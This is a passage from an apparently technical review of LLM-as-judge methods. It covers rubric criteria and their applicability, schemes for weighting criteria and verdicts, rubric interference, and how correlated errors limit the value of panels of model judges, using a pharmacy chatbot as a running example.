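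The individual criteria had improved mainly in coverage. Averaged over the 18 setups, coverage on the test pairs rose from about 17% to 50%, but accuracy rose only from about 60% to 62%. Accuracy on the training pairs fell from about 72% to 66%. This drop was probably an improvement too, because more of the original criteria's training accuracy was due to luck.

Tripling the coverage should still have helped a great deal if the criteria had made independent errors. Thirty criteria with 50% coverage cast about 15 votes per pair. If each vote were independently right 62% of the time, the majority would be right about 83% of the time. The actual figure was 64.6%, which is lower than three independent votes would achieve. The comparison is rough because coverage varied between criteria and setups, but it suggests that most of the new votes repeated information from other votes. For example, criteria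 about detail, examples and completeness will often all favour the same longer response, and will all be wrong when the annotator wanted a short one.

On Chatbot Arena, adding criteria beyond 20 to 30 made the majority vote less accurate, because weaker criteria began to outvote better ones. The judge had less to gain from refinement because it was already compensating for gaps in the original list. Clifford and colleagues conclude that once criteria meet a basic standard, their individual coverage and accuracy do little to predict how well they will work together.

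### Whether models cast the same votes

All of these results depend on votes that another model might have cast differently. To measure how much the models differ, Clifford and colleagues took ten original and ten refined criteria from each model and had all six models vote using them. They also reran individual models on the same criteria. The table shows the results for the original criteria.

| Question | Two different models agree | One model agrees with its own rerun |
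|---|---|---|
| Does the criterion apply? | 82.8% | 87.0% |
| If both answers are yes, which response does it favour? | 72.2% | 80.5% |

The models ran at temperature zero, which should make a model give its most likely answer every time. When rerun, however, a model contradicted its earlier vote on which response a criterion favoured almost 20% of the time. Two different models contradicted each other 28% of the time. Rerunning the same model therefore produced about 70% as much disagreement as switching models, and the remaining disagreement suggests that models interpret the same words differently. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, disagreed with the others most. Without it, agreement between models on the favoured response averages about 75%.

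The first row is hard to interpret because "not applicable" also includes ties. If one model votes for a slightly clearer response and another rates the two as equal, the software records a disagreement about whether the criterion applies, even though both models applied it.

The first row also looks better than it should, because most of the original criteria seldom apply. If two models each found a criterion applicable to a random 17% of pairs, they would agree 72% of the time by chance. Agreement of 82.8% would then mean a kappa of only about 0.39, compared with 0.44 for which response the criterion favours. Refinement may have made applicability clearer even though raw agreement on it fell to 80.9%, because at 50% coverage chance agreement is only 50% and kappa would be about 0.62. These kappas are only illustrative, since the sampled criteria may have had different coverage from the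 full lists. Agreement on the favoured response barely changed with refinement, ending at 73.0%.

People also find it harder to judge whether a criterion applies than to judge which response shows more of it. In the Feedback Forensics study, the two human annotators agreed 82% of the time on whether a trait was relevant, with an average kappa of 0.34. When both found it relevant, they agreed 88% of the time on which response showed more of it, with an average kappa of 0.60 over the traits for which Findeis and colleagues could calculate it. For politeness, kappa on relevance was 0.09. A rubric therefore needs to define when a criterion applies as carefully as it defines how to meet it.

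Changing the judge can alter conclusions about particular traits. Findeis and colleagues repeated their comparison of model families with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The new judge ranked models in a similar order on most traits, but the difference in strength between two families typically shifted by about 0.1 and at most by 0.54. They recommend checking any such difference with a judge from another company.

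### Verdicts and the judge's own scores

The model judge in these experiments chooses a response without first scoring it on each criterion. If a judge gives both criterion scores and an overall verdict, researchers can check whether the verdict follows from the scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. In a single answer, each judge compared a response with one from a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The judgments ranged from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, and the researchers converted them to scores from 1 to 5.

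They then looked for a formula that would predict the overall score from the other five. The simplest version is a weighted sum,

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the overall score in case $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is that criterion's weight, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the formula fails to explain. A second version adds squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines criteria in a more complicated way. Feuer and colleagues call the share of variation that the better formula explains schematic adherence.

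| Judge | Share of variation in overall scores explained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55.4% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 48.1% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 39.4–40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 9.5–12.6% |

For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, the five scores explain almost nothing about the overall verdict. A developer who used them to find out why a response lost would probably be misled. The more complicated formula added at most four percentage points for any judge, so interactions between the scores do not fully account for what is missing.

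However, a judge can follow its instructions and still get a low figure. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion matters for the kind of question being asked. If a judge therefore gave correctness more weight in mathematics and style more weight in fiction, one fixed set of weights could not fully predict its verdicts. Missing answers may also lower the figure, because the software recorded "no preference" when it could not extract a verdict. If this happened to the overall verdict but not to the criterion scores, the two would match less closely even if the judge had been consistent.

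The five criteria were also hard to tell apart, with rank correlations between them often above 0.93 (1 would mean identical rankings). Scoring each criterion in a separate request changed the scores considerably but kept the models in much the same order. Feuer and colleagues tested only one benchmark and one rubric, so other rubrics might produce more distinct scores.

A leaderboard can hide problems like these. When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into ratings for whole models, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. They argue that the conversion hides uncertainty. Combining hundreds of verdicts also cancels much of the random error, so a ranking may be stable even when the criteria explain few of the individual verdicts. A pharmacy choosing between two chatbots could perhaps rely on such a ranking, but it could not use the same judge to explain why a particular answer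 about paracetamol failed.

### Past choices as a standard of quality

A pipeline that recovers past choices can imitate the people who made them, whether or not they chose well. In the reversed AlpacaEval test, GPT-4o's score of 66.4% counts as a success even though every match means picking the response that people rejected.

Ordinary labels can have the same problem, though it is less obvious. Findeis and colleagues tested a criterion that favours "overly lengthy" responses on 5,115 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and 7,490 from PRISM. It applied to 97% of the pairs in both datasets and matched about 57% and 58% of the choices, respectively. A method that ranks criteria by net correct votes would rank it highly, and a chatbot trained with that ranking would learn to write overly long responses. But the annotators may have chosen longer responses because they often contain more information,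 and we cannot tell from the votes whether they wanted the information or the length.

Very different lists of criteria can also recover human choices about equally well. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 proposed criteria about relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while GPT-4o-mini proposed criteria about practical advice and inviting the user to say more. When each model judged with its own list, DeepSeek v3.1 recovered 65.7% of the test choices and GPT-4o-mini recovered 66.0%. Clifford and colleagues picked this example because the scores were so close, but it still shows that a good score is not enough to infer the annotators' reasons.

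These methods are more useful for finding problems in a set of choices before anyone trains on it. If the pharmacy discovered that its pharmacists had been rewarding length, it could ask them to relabel some pairs with clearer instructions. It could also look at the pairs on which two combination rules disagree. Clifford and colleagues suggest sending these unstable cases to people, because such cases can reveal a vague criterion or a conflict that the rubric does not settle.

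To find out whether its judges recognise good responses, the pharmacy would need labels that depend on more than preference, such as whether the dose is correct. It would also need to examine dangerous cases separately. If 10 of its 1,000 pairs involved an overdose, getting all 10 wrong instead of right would lower overall accuracy by only one percentage point, about the gap between the model judge and the majority vote with refined criteria. Refusals are most likely in those dangerous cases, but Clifford and colleagues record only A, B or "not applicable", so their results cannot show how any of the five rules would perform when a judge refuses.

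## Experiments on choosing and weighting rubric criteria

A pipeline can decide which criteria apply to each case before judging starts, instead of letting the judge answer "not applicable". HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 medical benchmark, works this way. Physicians wrote rubrics for its 5,000 conversations, and most criteria are specific to a single conversation. If the pharmacy did the same, it would include asking for the patient's weight in the toddler's rubric but not in the adult's.

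HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria that many conversations share, such as whether the response sends people with an emergency to urgent care. Physicians classify the situation in each conversation, and the rubric includes a consensus criterion only where they agree that it is relevant. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for faults. The judge decides only whether the response meets each criterion. *CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models with rubrics, scores each response in the same way. Its formula is the same as Autorubric's, with only the positive points in the denominator.

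The judge therefore applies the same criteria to every response to a question, which avoids the unfair comparisons that skipping criteria can cause. But if the physicians include a criterion that doesn't belong, a judge that can only answer yes or no cannot report the mistake. Whether a criterion applies can also depend on the response. For example, a judge cannot check "Cites its sources correctly" if a response has no citations, and nobody knows in advance which responses will include them.

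### Automatic passes and failures

When a criterion does not apply, a judge given a yes-or-no prompt must still give a verdict, and the wording often determines which one. Zhu and colleagues tell the judge in their prompt that the response "Apples are red" satisfies the criterion "Does not mention strawberries". This is logically correct, but any text that omits strawberries, even an empty one, satisfies that criterion. Instructions for writing rubrics can encourage such criteria. *Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating rubrics, asks the model that writes them to anticipate flaws in responses and adds that the resulting criteria will often begin with "Does not".

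Other prompts require the judge to fail some responses automatically. The judge in *RubricArmor* (2026) must return a fail when required content is missing, and a prompt in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tells the judge to answer "no" when a response does not mention the criterion's content. Both instructions make sense for a criterion such as "states the correct dose", but they would also fail a response to an adult for not asking about a child's weight, if the rubric included that criterion.

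Suppose that a share $u$ of a rubric's points belongs to criteria that do not apply, and that the response would score $q$ on the rest. If a share $t$ of the inapplicable points passes automatically, the score is

$$(1-u)\,q + u\,t.$$

With ten equally weighted criteria, four of which do not apply, a response that meets three of the other six should score 0.50. It scores 0.70 if the inapplicable criteria count as passes and 0.30 if they count as failures. A response that meets all six should score 1, and still does if the inapplicable criteria count as passes, but it scores 0.60 if they count as failures. If the pass mark is 0.65, the first response is wrongly accepted when they count as passes, and the second is wrongly rejected when they count as failures. Both methods shrink the gap between the two responses from 0.50 to 0.30.

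Their order stays the same because the same criteria are automatic for both. This no longer holds when applicability depends on the response. Suppose one response gives five references, one of them wrong, and another gives none. The first fails "Contains no incorrect references" and the second passes, so a chatbot trained on this criterion could learn to stop giving references. "Cites its sources correctly" is no better, because a judge could reasonably pass the second response for making no mistakes or fail it for citing nothing. The pharmacy could instead award points for giving at least one reference and deduct points for a wrong one.

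Negative points also prevent some automatic passes. Suppose a response to a question about hay fever earns 10 of 20 points, or 0.50. Adding a criterion worth 5 points for "does not give false reassurance about an overdose" raises the score to 15/25, or 0.60. Deducting 5 points for giving false reassurance instead would leave the score at 0.50. Rao and Callison-Burch support this approach in Autorubric's default prompt, which tells the judge whether a criterion describes a desired trait or an error and defines "met" to mean that the trait or error is present. However, a penalty worded as an omission, such as "fails to ask for the child's weight", would deduct points from every response to an adult.

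### Weighting criteria by importance

Three studies from October 2026 change how much each criterion counts. All three use only pass or fail verdicts, and none separates a criterion's importance from whether it applies.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the importance of criteria by comparing them in pairs. Its method, ICW, gives a model the user's question and the rubric, and asks which of two criteria matters more for judging responses to that question. It asks twice, with the order swapped, and counts a preference only if both answers agree. The results go into a table where the entry $a_{ij}$ is a fixed ratio, such as 2, if criterion $i$ is preferred to criterion $j$, the inverse of that ratio if $j$ is preferred, and 1 otherwise. Ideally, the weights would satisfy $a_{ij} = w_i/w_j$ for every pair. Because the answers are rarely fully consistent, ICW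 takes the weights from the table's principal eigenvector, a standard way to get one set of weights from many comparisons.

For example, suppose the correct dose is judged more important than agreement with the leaflet, and both are judged more important than a friendly tone. If each preference is given a ratio of 2, the weights are 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. If tone were instead judged more important than dose, the preferences would form a cycle and all three weights would be equal. ICW measures such inconsistency and, when it is too high, repeats all the comparisons with the earlier answers and reasons shown. Ten criteria need 90 requests per round, but the resulting weights apply to every response to the same question.

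Yang and colleagues tested ICW on six sets of response pairs with known preferences. They compared it with equal weights and seven other methods, using the same criteria and verdicts for every method. GPT-4.1 chose the weights and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite judged the responses. The table shows how often four of the methods gave the preferred response the higher score, with a tie counting as half. "Direct" means asking the model to assign all the weights at once. RRD-WU, the strongest of the seven, gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts are correlated and ignores how important each criterion is.

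| Benchmark | Equal weights | Direct | RRD-WU | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

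The largest gain over equal weights is 4.2 percentage points, which Yang and colleagues report as a relative gain of 5.79%. The average gain is 2.6 points for ICW, 1.7 for RRD-WU and 0.2 for direct weighting. Yang and colleagues chose the ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may make ICW look slightly better than it is. However, averaged over four benchmarks, ICW beat RRD-WU with every ratio they tried from 2 upwards. Asking about all pairs in one request lowered accuracy on JudgeBench from 78.3% to 75.8%, slightly below the accuracy with equal weights.

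RRD-WU's results suggest that much of the available gain comes from not counting the same quality twice. ICW does little about duplicates, because near-copies tie with one another and each keeps its own weight. For example, if an essential criterion gets twice the weight of each of eight copies of a minor one, its weight is 0.2 and the copies' combined weight is 0.8.

ICW also never gives a criterion zero weight. A criterion about a child's body weight would probably lose every comparison when an adult asks the question, but in a rubric of three it would still have a weight of 0.20. Automatically failing the response on that criterion would then take away a fifth of its score, compared with a third under equal weights. A reader can't tell from the low weight whether the criterion is irrelevant or merely minor. Because ICW sets the weights before it receives a response, it cannot adjust the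 weight of a citation criterion when the response contains no citations to check.

Better weights also seemed to help in training. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with the scores as rewards. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 16.7% to 19.1% with equal weights and to 23.5% with ICW. They caution that the weighting model may not know enough to rank criteria in specialised fields such as healthcare.

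### Weighting verdicts by certainty

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, weight each verdict by how stable it is. Their method, URW, asks the judge about the same criterion with six differently worded prompts and takes the majority verdict. If five of the six answers are "met", the average is 5/6, which is 1/6 away from the verdict. The software then looks at about 2,000 verdicts with known correct labels and measures how far the judge's average was from the correct label in each. The weight of a new verdict is

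$$w = \frac{1 + \text{number of known cases with a distance at least as large}}{1 + \text{number of known cases}}.$$

This weight is a conformal p-value, which measures how unusual a new case would be among the known ones if the verdict were correct. Six matching answers always get a weight of 1. If 399 of 1,999 known cases had a distance of at least 1/3, a 4–2 verdict would get a weight of 400/2,000, or 0.20. URW then divides each weight by the sum of the weights for that response.

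If the new cases resemble the known ones, the method guarantees at most a 5% probability that a verdict is correct and gets a weight of 0.05 or less. It does not guarantee that wrong verdicts get low weights. If a judge makes the same mistake with all six prompts, that mistake gets full weight.

Pan and colleagues tested URW on five benchmarks with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max and GLM 5.3 as judges. They compared it with equal weights and with four other ways of using uncertainty. One of these repeats the same prompt with some randomness and weights criteria by the share of votes, and another rejects uncertain verdicts at a fixed cutoff. URW had the highest accuracy in all 15 combinations of judge and benchmark. It beat equal weights by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points, and by 4.7 on average. Some of this gain comes from taking the majority of the six answers, which raised accuracy by about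 1.2 points on average even with equal weights.

Certainty is a poor guide to applicability, though. A judge will probably give the same verdict every time on whether a response avoids mentioning strawberries, so URW would give this automatic pass full weight. Suppose a rubric has two automatic passes and two criteria that apply, one clearly met and the other unmet by a 4–2 vote. The response meets half of the applicable criteria. Equal weights give it 0.75, and URW gives it 3/3.2, or 0.94, because the unmet criterion has a weight of only 0.2. Training on such scores could reward responses whose faults are hard to judge. URW may reduce the weight of "cites its sources correctly" when there are no citations, if the judge's answers vary, but it would also reduce the weight of a difficult criterion that does apply.

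Choosing the right criteria mattered more than weighting them. On RubricBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro with equal weights was right 78.0% of the time using rubrics that people had checked, but only 50.1% of the time using rubrics that a model had written. Weighting the criteria with URW raised these figures to 80.2% and 51.5%. On ResearchQA, accuracy with equal weights was 63.3% for the checked rubrics and 55.3% for the model-written ones, and URW raised these to 69.8% and 56.2%. With model-written rubrics, URW therefore added less than 1.5 percentage points on either benchmark.

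### Crediting the relevant part of a response

Zhu and colleagues leave the criteria's points unchanged but alter how a model learns from them. In the usual training method, the model writes several responses to a question and learns from how each one's score compares with the group's average. If a response scores above average, training reinforces all of it, including the parts that failed a criterion. The CoCA method first calculates each criterion's contribution,

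$$A_{ij} = \frac{s_j\,(z_{ij} - \bar z_j)}{\text{total positive points}},$$

where $s_j$ is the criterion's points, $z_{ij}$ is 1 if response $i$ meets it and 0 if not, and $\bar z_j$ is the average for the group.

The pharmacy's rubric gives 10 points for the dose, 6 for agreeing with the leaflet and 4 for advice on seeing a doctor. A response might get the dose right, as half of its group does, but omit the advice, which three-quarters of the group includes. If every response agrees with the leaflet, the contributions are +0.25 for the dose, −0.15 for the advice and 0 for the leaflet. Ordinary training would apply the total of +0.10 equally to every word. CoCA instead concentrates each nonzero contribution on the words relevant to its criterion. It finds these words by showing the model each criterion and measuring how much the model's predictions change at each point in the response.

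This comparison removes automatic verdicts when the whole group gets the same one, because the contribution is then zero. However, a positive criterion that the whole group passes or fails still adds to the total in the denominator. Adding one worth 5 points would shrink every other contribution by a fifth, so questions with many inapplicable criteria would have less influence on training. If the judge gives inconsistent verdicts on an inapplicable criterion, CoCA will wrongly credit or blame words for the inconsistency.

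Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on about 18,000 medical and 18,000 scientific questions, averaging about 7.5 criteria each. Across seven benchmarks, its average score rose from 55.3% before training to 60.3% with ordinary rubric training and 64.5% with CoCA. On HealthBench, the scores were 41.9%, 47.5% and 54.3%. On the medical test questions, the model trained with CoCA met 46.3% of the criteria it had failed before training, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training. It failed 8.6% of the criteria it had previously met, compared with 10.8%. CoCA had a similar advantage when a second judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rescored the same responses.

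When Zhu and colleagues shuffled the credits among the words without changing their sizes, the average fell to 53.1%, below the untrained model's. CoCA therefore depends on crediting the right words. The experiments do not test whether the verdicts the credits were based on were correct, or whether the criteria belonged in the rubric.

### Judging criteria together or separately

Zhu and colleagues' judge assesses the whole rubric in one request, whereas Pan and colleagues' judge assesses one criterion at a time. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) examines how much this choice matters and finds rubric interference, where a judge's verdict on one criterion changes depending on which other criteria are in the request and in what order.

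On HealthBench conversations with up to ten criteria each, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in both modes on 88.7% of criteria, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. Most of this drop comes from requiring every verdict to match, since ten independent verdicts that each match 88.7% of the time would all match about 30% of the time. When the request stayed the same, the judges agreed with their own repeated verdicts at least 98% of the time, so random variation does not explain the changes.

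Interference was worse on ResearchQA, where the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4. Qwen3-32B's scores differed from those it gave when scoring each criterion separately, by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria in the request and 0.36 with eight. When the researchers added criteria from unrelated conversations, all of its scores stayed the same in only 20% of cases. Such criteria should not affect the other scores, so a rubric with many inapplicable items may distort the verdicts on the rest as well as adding automatic passes and failures.

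In one example, a criterion was whether reliable evidence or citations supported the response. The response filled in a blank with a plausible phrase and cited nothing. Qwen3-14B gave it 3 out of 5 when this was the only criterion and 2 out of 5 when two others were present.

Judging criteria separately is not always better than judging them together, as related criteria may sometimes give a judge useful context. With GPT-4.1's verdicts as the reference on HealthBench, Qwen3-8B agreed 72.9% of the time when judging separately and 77.3% when judging together. Qwen3-32B did slightly better separately, at 83.0% against 81.5%. Training Qwen3-8B to give the same verdicts together as it gave separately raised its consistency between the two modes from 81.9% to 87.4%, but lowered its agreement with GPT-4.1 in both. GPT-4.1 can be wrong too, but these results show that a more consistent judge is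 not necessarily more accurate.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five grading methods against expert scores:

- The single-rubric method gives the judge the whole rubric and asks for one score.
- The list-of-items method sends a separate yes-or-no request for each item and adds up the answers.
- Criteria decomposition uses a model to break a general rubric into weighted subcriteria.
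- Metaprompting uses a model to rewrite the rubric in more detail.
- Prompt optimisation with the software DSPy searches for instructions that reduce errors on artificial examples.

The judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, their mini versions and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all now old. The list-of-items method is the closest test of judging criteria separately. On 48 biology answers with between 1 and 22 items each, it reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's average error from 26.3% of the scale to 15.5%, and also reduced the error of the two mini models. GPT-4.1's error rose from 12.0% to 14.4%, and GPT-4o's rose too. With so few answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. On a second test, in which AI agents tried to order DNA, all five judges had a higher average error with the list-of-items method than with the single rubric.

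Criteria decomposition did worse than the single rubric in every comparison. On HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, it raised GPT-4.1's error from 9.8% to 23.5%. But Dev and colleagues had also changed the criteria and fitted the weights to artificial examples, so the result does not show that using separate requests is itself worse. They did not test decomposition and the list-of-items method on the same dataset.

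In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) got better results from separate requests. Their judge graded how relevant a passage was to a search query on four fixed criteria, one at a time, then used the grades to choose an overall label. With the small model Llama-3-8B, the resulting ranking of search systems correlated at 0.994 with the human ranking, compared with 0.989 for an established single-prompt method. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.994 and 0.993. The small model took more than five times as long with separate criteria.

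However, only 39% of the small model's labels for individual passages matched the human ones. Most of the large errors were labels that were too generous, but this affected all the search systems alike and so barely changed their ranking. Farzi and Dietz's four grades make a verdict easier to inspect, but the lowest grade, zero, covers both passages that are not relevant and passages that provide no information. A reader therefore cannot tell from a zero whether the passage failed the criterion or gave the judge nothing to assess.

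## Experiments comparing panels of judges with human labels

A pipeline can also add judges instead of changing how one judge applies the criteria. This idea spread after *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared a panel of three small models with GPT-4, then the usual single judge. The panel was Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, each from a different company. Each judge decided whether a chatbot's answer to a factual question contained the reference answer, and the panel followed the majority. The table shows each judge's agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, on three sets of questions.

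| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel agreed with people more than GPT-4 did on all three sets, at less than a seventh of the cost. Its ranking of chatbots was also closer to the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena, with a correlation of 0.917 compared with 0.817 for GPT-4. A panel can also reduce the effect of a judge favouring itself. In one test, every model that also served as a judge was scored most generously when it judged itself.

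These results made panels attractive, but GPT-4 was a weak baseline. When Verga and colleagues instructed it not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, which matched GPT-3.5's. The panel's kappa was higher than its best member's by 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA, but lower by 0.006 on HotpotQA. The experiment is good evidence that three cheap judges can replace an expensive one, but it only weakly supports using all three instead of the best of them.

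### Nine judges and two effective votes

In May 2026, Kohli compared a larger panel with its best member. Its nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations for a situation. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. Every item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

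Kohli measured how far the judges shared their mistakes by calculating the correlation φ between the errors of each pair. It is 0 if the two judges' errors are independent, and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same items. The average on MNLI was 0.391. For two judges who are each wrong on 30% of items, this correlation means that both are wrong on about 17% of items, compared with 9% if their errors were independent.

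The effective number of votes follows from the average correlation. If $k$ judges are about equally accurate and make independent errors, the average of their votes has $1/k$ of the variance of a single vote. Correlation multiplies that variance by $1+(k-1)\bar\varphi$, so the panel's average is only as precise as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 9/4.128, or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. But the pharmacy could not keep any two of the nine and expect the same result, because those two would also share errors and would be worth only about 1.4 votes.

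The table compares the panel's accuracy with that of its best member. It also includes RewardBench, a set of paired responses that is closer to a judge's usual work. The last column comes from simulations in which each judge kept its own error rate at each difficulty level but the judges erred independently.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
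| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item. The judges all gave the same label on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%), whereas independent judges would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts. Accuracy was still higher on the unanimous items (90.9%) than on the other 681 (63.1%).

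Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the temperature left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Choosing judges from different companies did not help much either. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

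By the same formula, losing one of the nine judges at random would reduce the effective number only from 2.18 to 2.14. Removing a single judge raised MNLI accuracy in six of the nine cases, by 1.3 points when that judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. A few randomly missing votes in a large panel therefore do almost no harm, unlike refusals that cluster on dangerous cases.

However, nine effective votes would be an unrealistic target. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item, and the same formula gave only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. The human labellers did not influence one another, so the loss comes from the items, some of which mislead people too. The judges' result of about two votes is still poor compared with the human figure, but the shortfall is smaller than a comparison with nine suggests.

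The limit has also held for much larger panels. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) put 32 judges on the same three language datasets and got 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes. They also took the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of the strongest with models from the lower half of the ranking, whose errors overlapped less. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, but they searched for these panels on the same items they used to score them, so part of the gain may be due to chance.

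### Better ways to combine correlated votes

Kohli also tried to recover the lost accuracy with better rules for combining votes. One rule weighted each vote by the judge's accuracy on other items. Another, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, needs no correct labels. It takes the majority verdicts as provisional answers, estimates from them how often each judge confuses one label with another, uses those rates to revise the answers, and repeats the last two steps until the answers stop changing.

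Weighting votes by the judges' accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other datasets. The Dawid-Skene method gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI, or 10.5% of the gap to the accuracy of independent judges, but lost 1.3 points on MNLI. A third rule, which used the correlations between the judges' errors, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

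Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can make up for correlated votes, but the test of accuracy weights is too weak to support this. On MNLI, the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64.4% to 71.8%. The four best judges have a combined weight of 2.78 and the other five have 3.30, so these weights can break ties, of which there were 11, but cannot overturn a majority. Giving one judge all the weight is also a weighting scheme, and on SNLI it would have closed 46% of the distance if the pharmacy had known which judge to choose.

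*CARE*, a combination method unrelated to the training method of the same name, models the judges' shared errors directly. It assumes that hidden influences drive the scores, including the quality of the response and perhaps its length or formatting. It measures how each pair of judges' scores vary together after accounting for the rest of the panel, and separates links between particular judges from influences that affect many judges at once. It treats the strongest of these wider influences as quality and gives more weight to the judges whose scores depend on it most.

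The developers tested CARE on 12 datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small models. On the six datasets with numerical scores, CARE always had the lowest error. Its largest improvement over a majority vote was a 26.8% reduction in error, but on that dataset a plain average was also much better than the majority vote, and CARE's error was only 9% lower than the average's. On the six datasets with two possible answers, CARE's version for such data always beat the majority vote, by 3 to 21 percentage points. The Dawid-Skene method was worse than the majority vote on three of these six. On one set of paired responses, Dawid-Skene was right 55.1% of the time and the majority vote 70.1%, probably because Dawid-Skene counted shared errors as evidence of accuracy.

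These results are better than Kohli's argument would suggest, although Kohli did not test CARE. They do not show whether CARE can beat the best judge, because the main comparisons leave out individual judges. CARE's central assumption may also fail. If confident wording affected every judge's scores in the pharmacy's panel more than correct doses did, confidence would be the strongest shared influence, and CARE would give the most weight to the judges most misled by confidence. The developers suggest checking with a small set of human ratings when this seems likely.

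### Repeating each other's confident mistakes

A judge that works differently might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this in autumn 2026 with two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They compared each with three ordinary language-model judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on nine rubric datasets with human labels.

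The analysis covered the 12 wrong answers about which each decision model was most confident in each of the seven datasets that mainly used rating scales. That gave 84 errors per decision model and 252 verdicts from the three language models on the same questions. For Jev's errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of the 252 verdicts (96.0%).

Judges would repeat some errors even if they erred independently, because certain wrong answers are common. If people rate a response 4 and Jev rates it 3, the fair comparison is how often a language-model judge answers 3 on other responses that people rated 4 on that criterion. By this measure, independent errors would have produced 50.3% repetition for Jev. For the Decider, 86.5% of errors were repeated, compared with 47.9% expected from independent errors. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated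 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

Adding a second judge therefore improves accuracy less than it appears to. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated pipelines in which a decision model answered first and passed uncertain cases to a language model. Even when they used the correct answers to choose the cutoff, no pipeline with one of the three low-priced judges as its second stage beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. Taking the median verdict of several judges never gave a statistically significant improvement over the most accurate one. The pipelines often cut costs by more than half, which may justify using them.

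The judges also agreed with one another more than with people on all seven scale-based datasets. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot replies, the average kappa was 0.66 between Jev and the language models, and 0.31 between these judges and the human labels. Shared training could explain this, or the human raters may have followed conventions that the judges' rubrics left out. A missing convention might also explain why Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings than people did on six of the seven datasets.

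### Average judges and best judges

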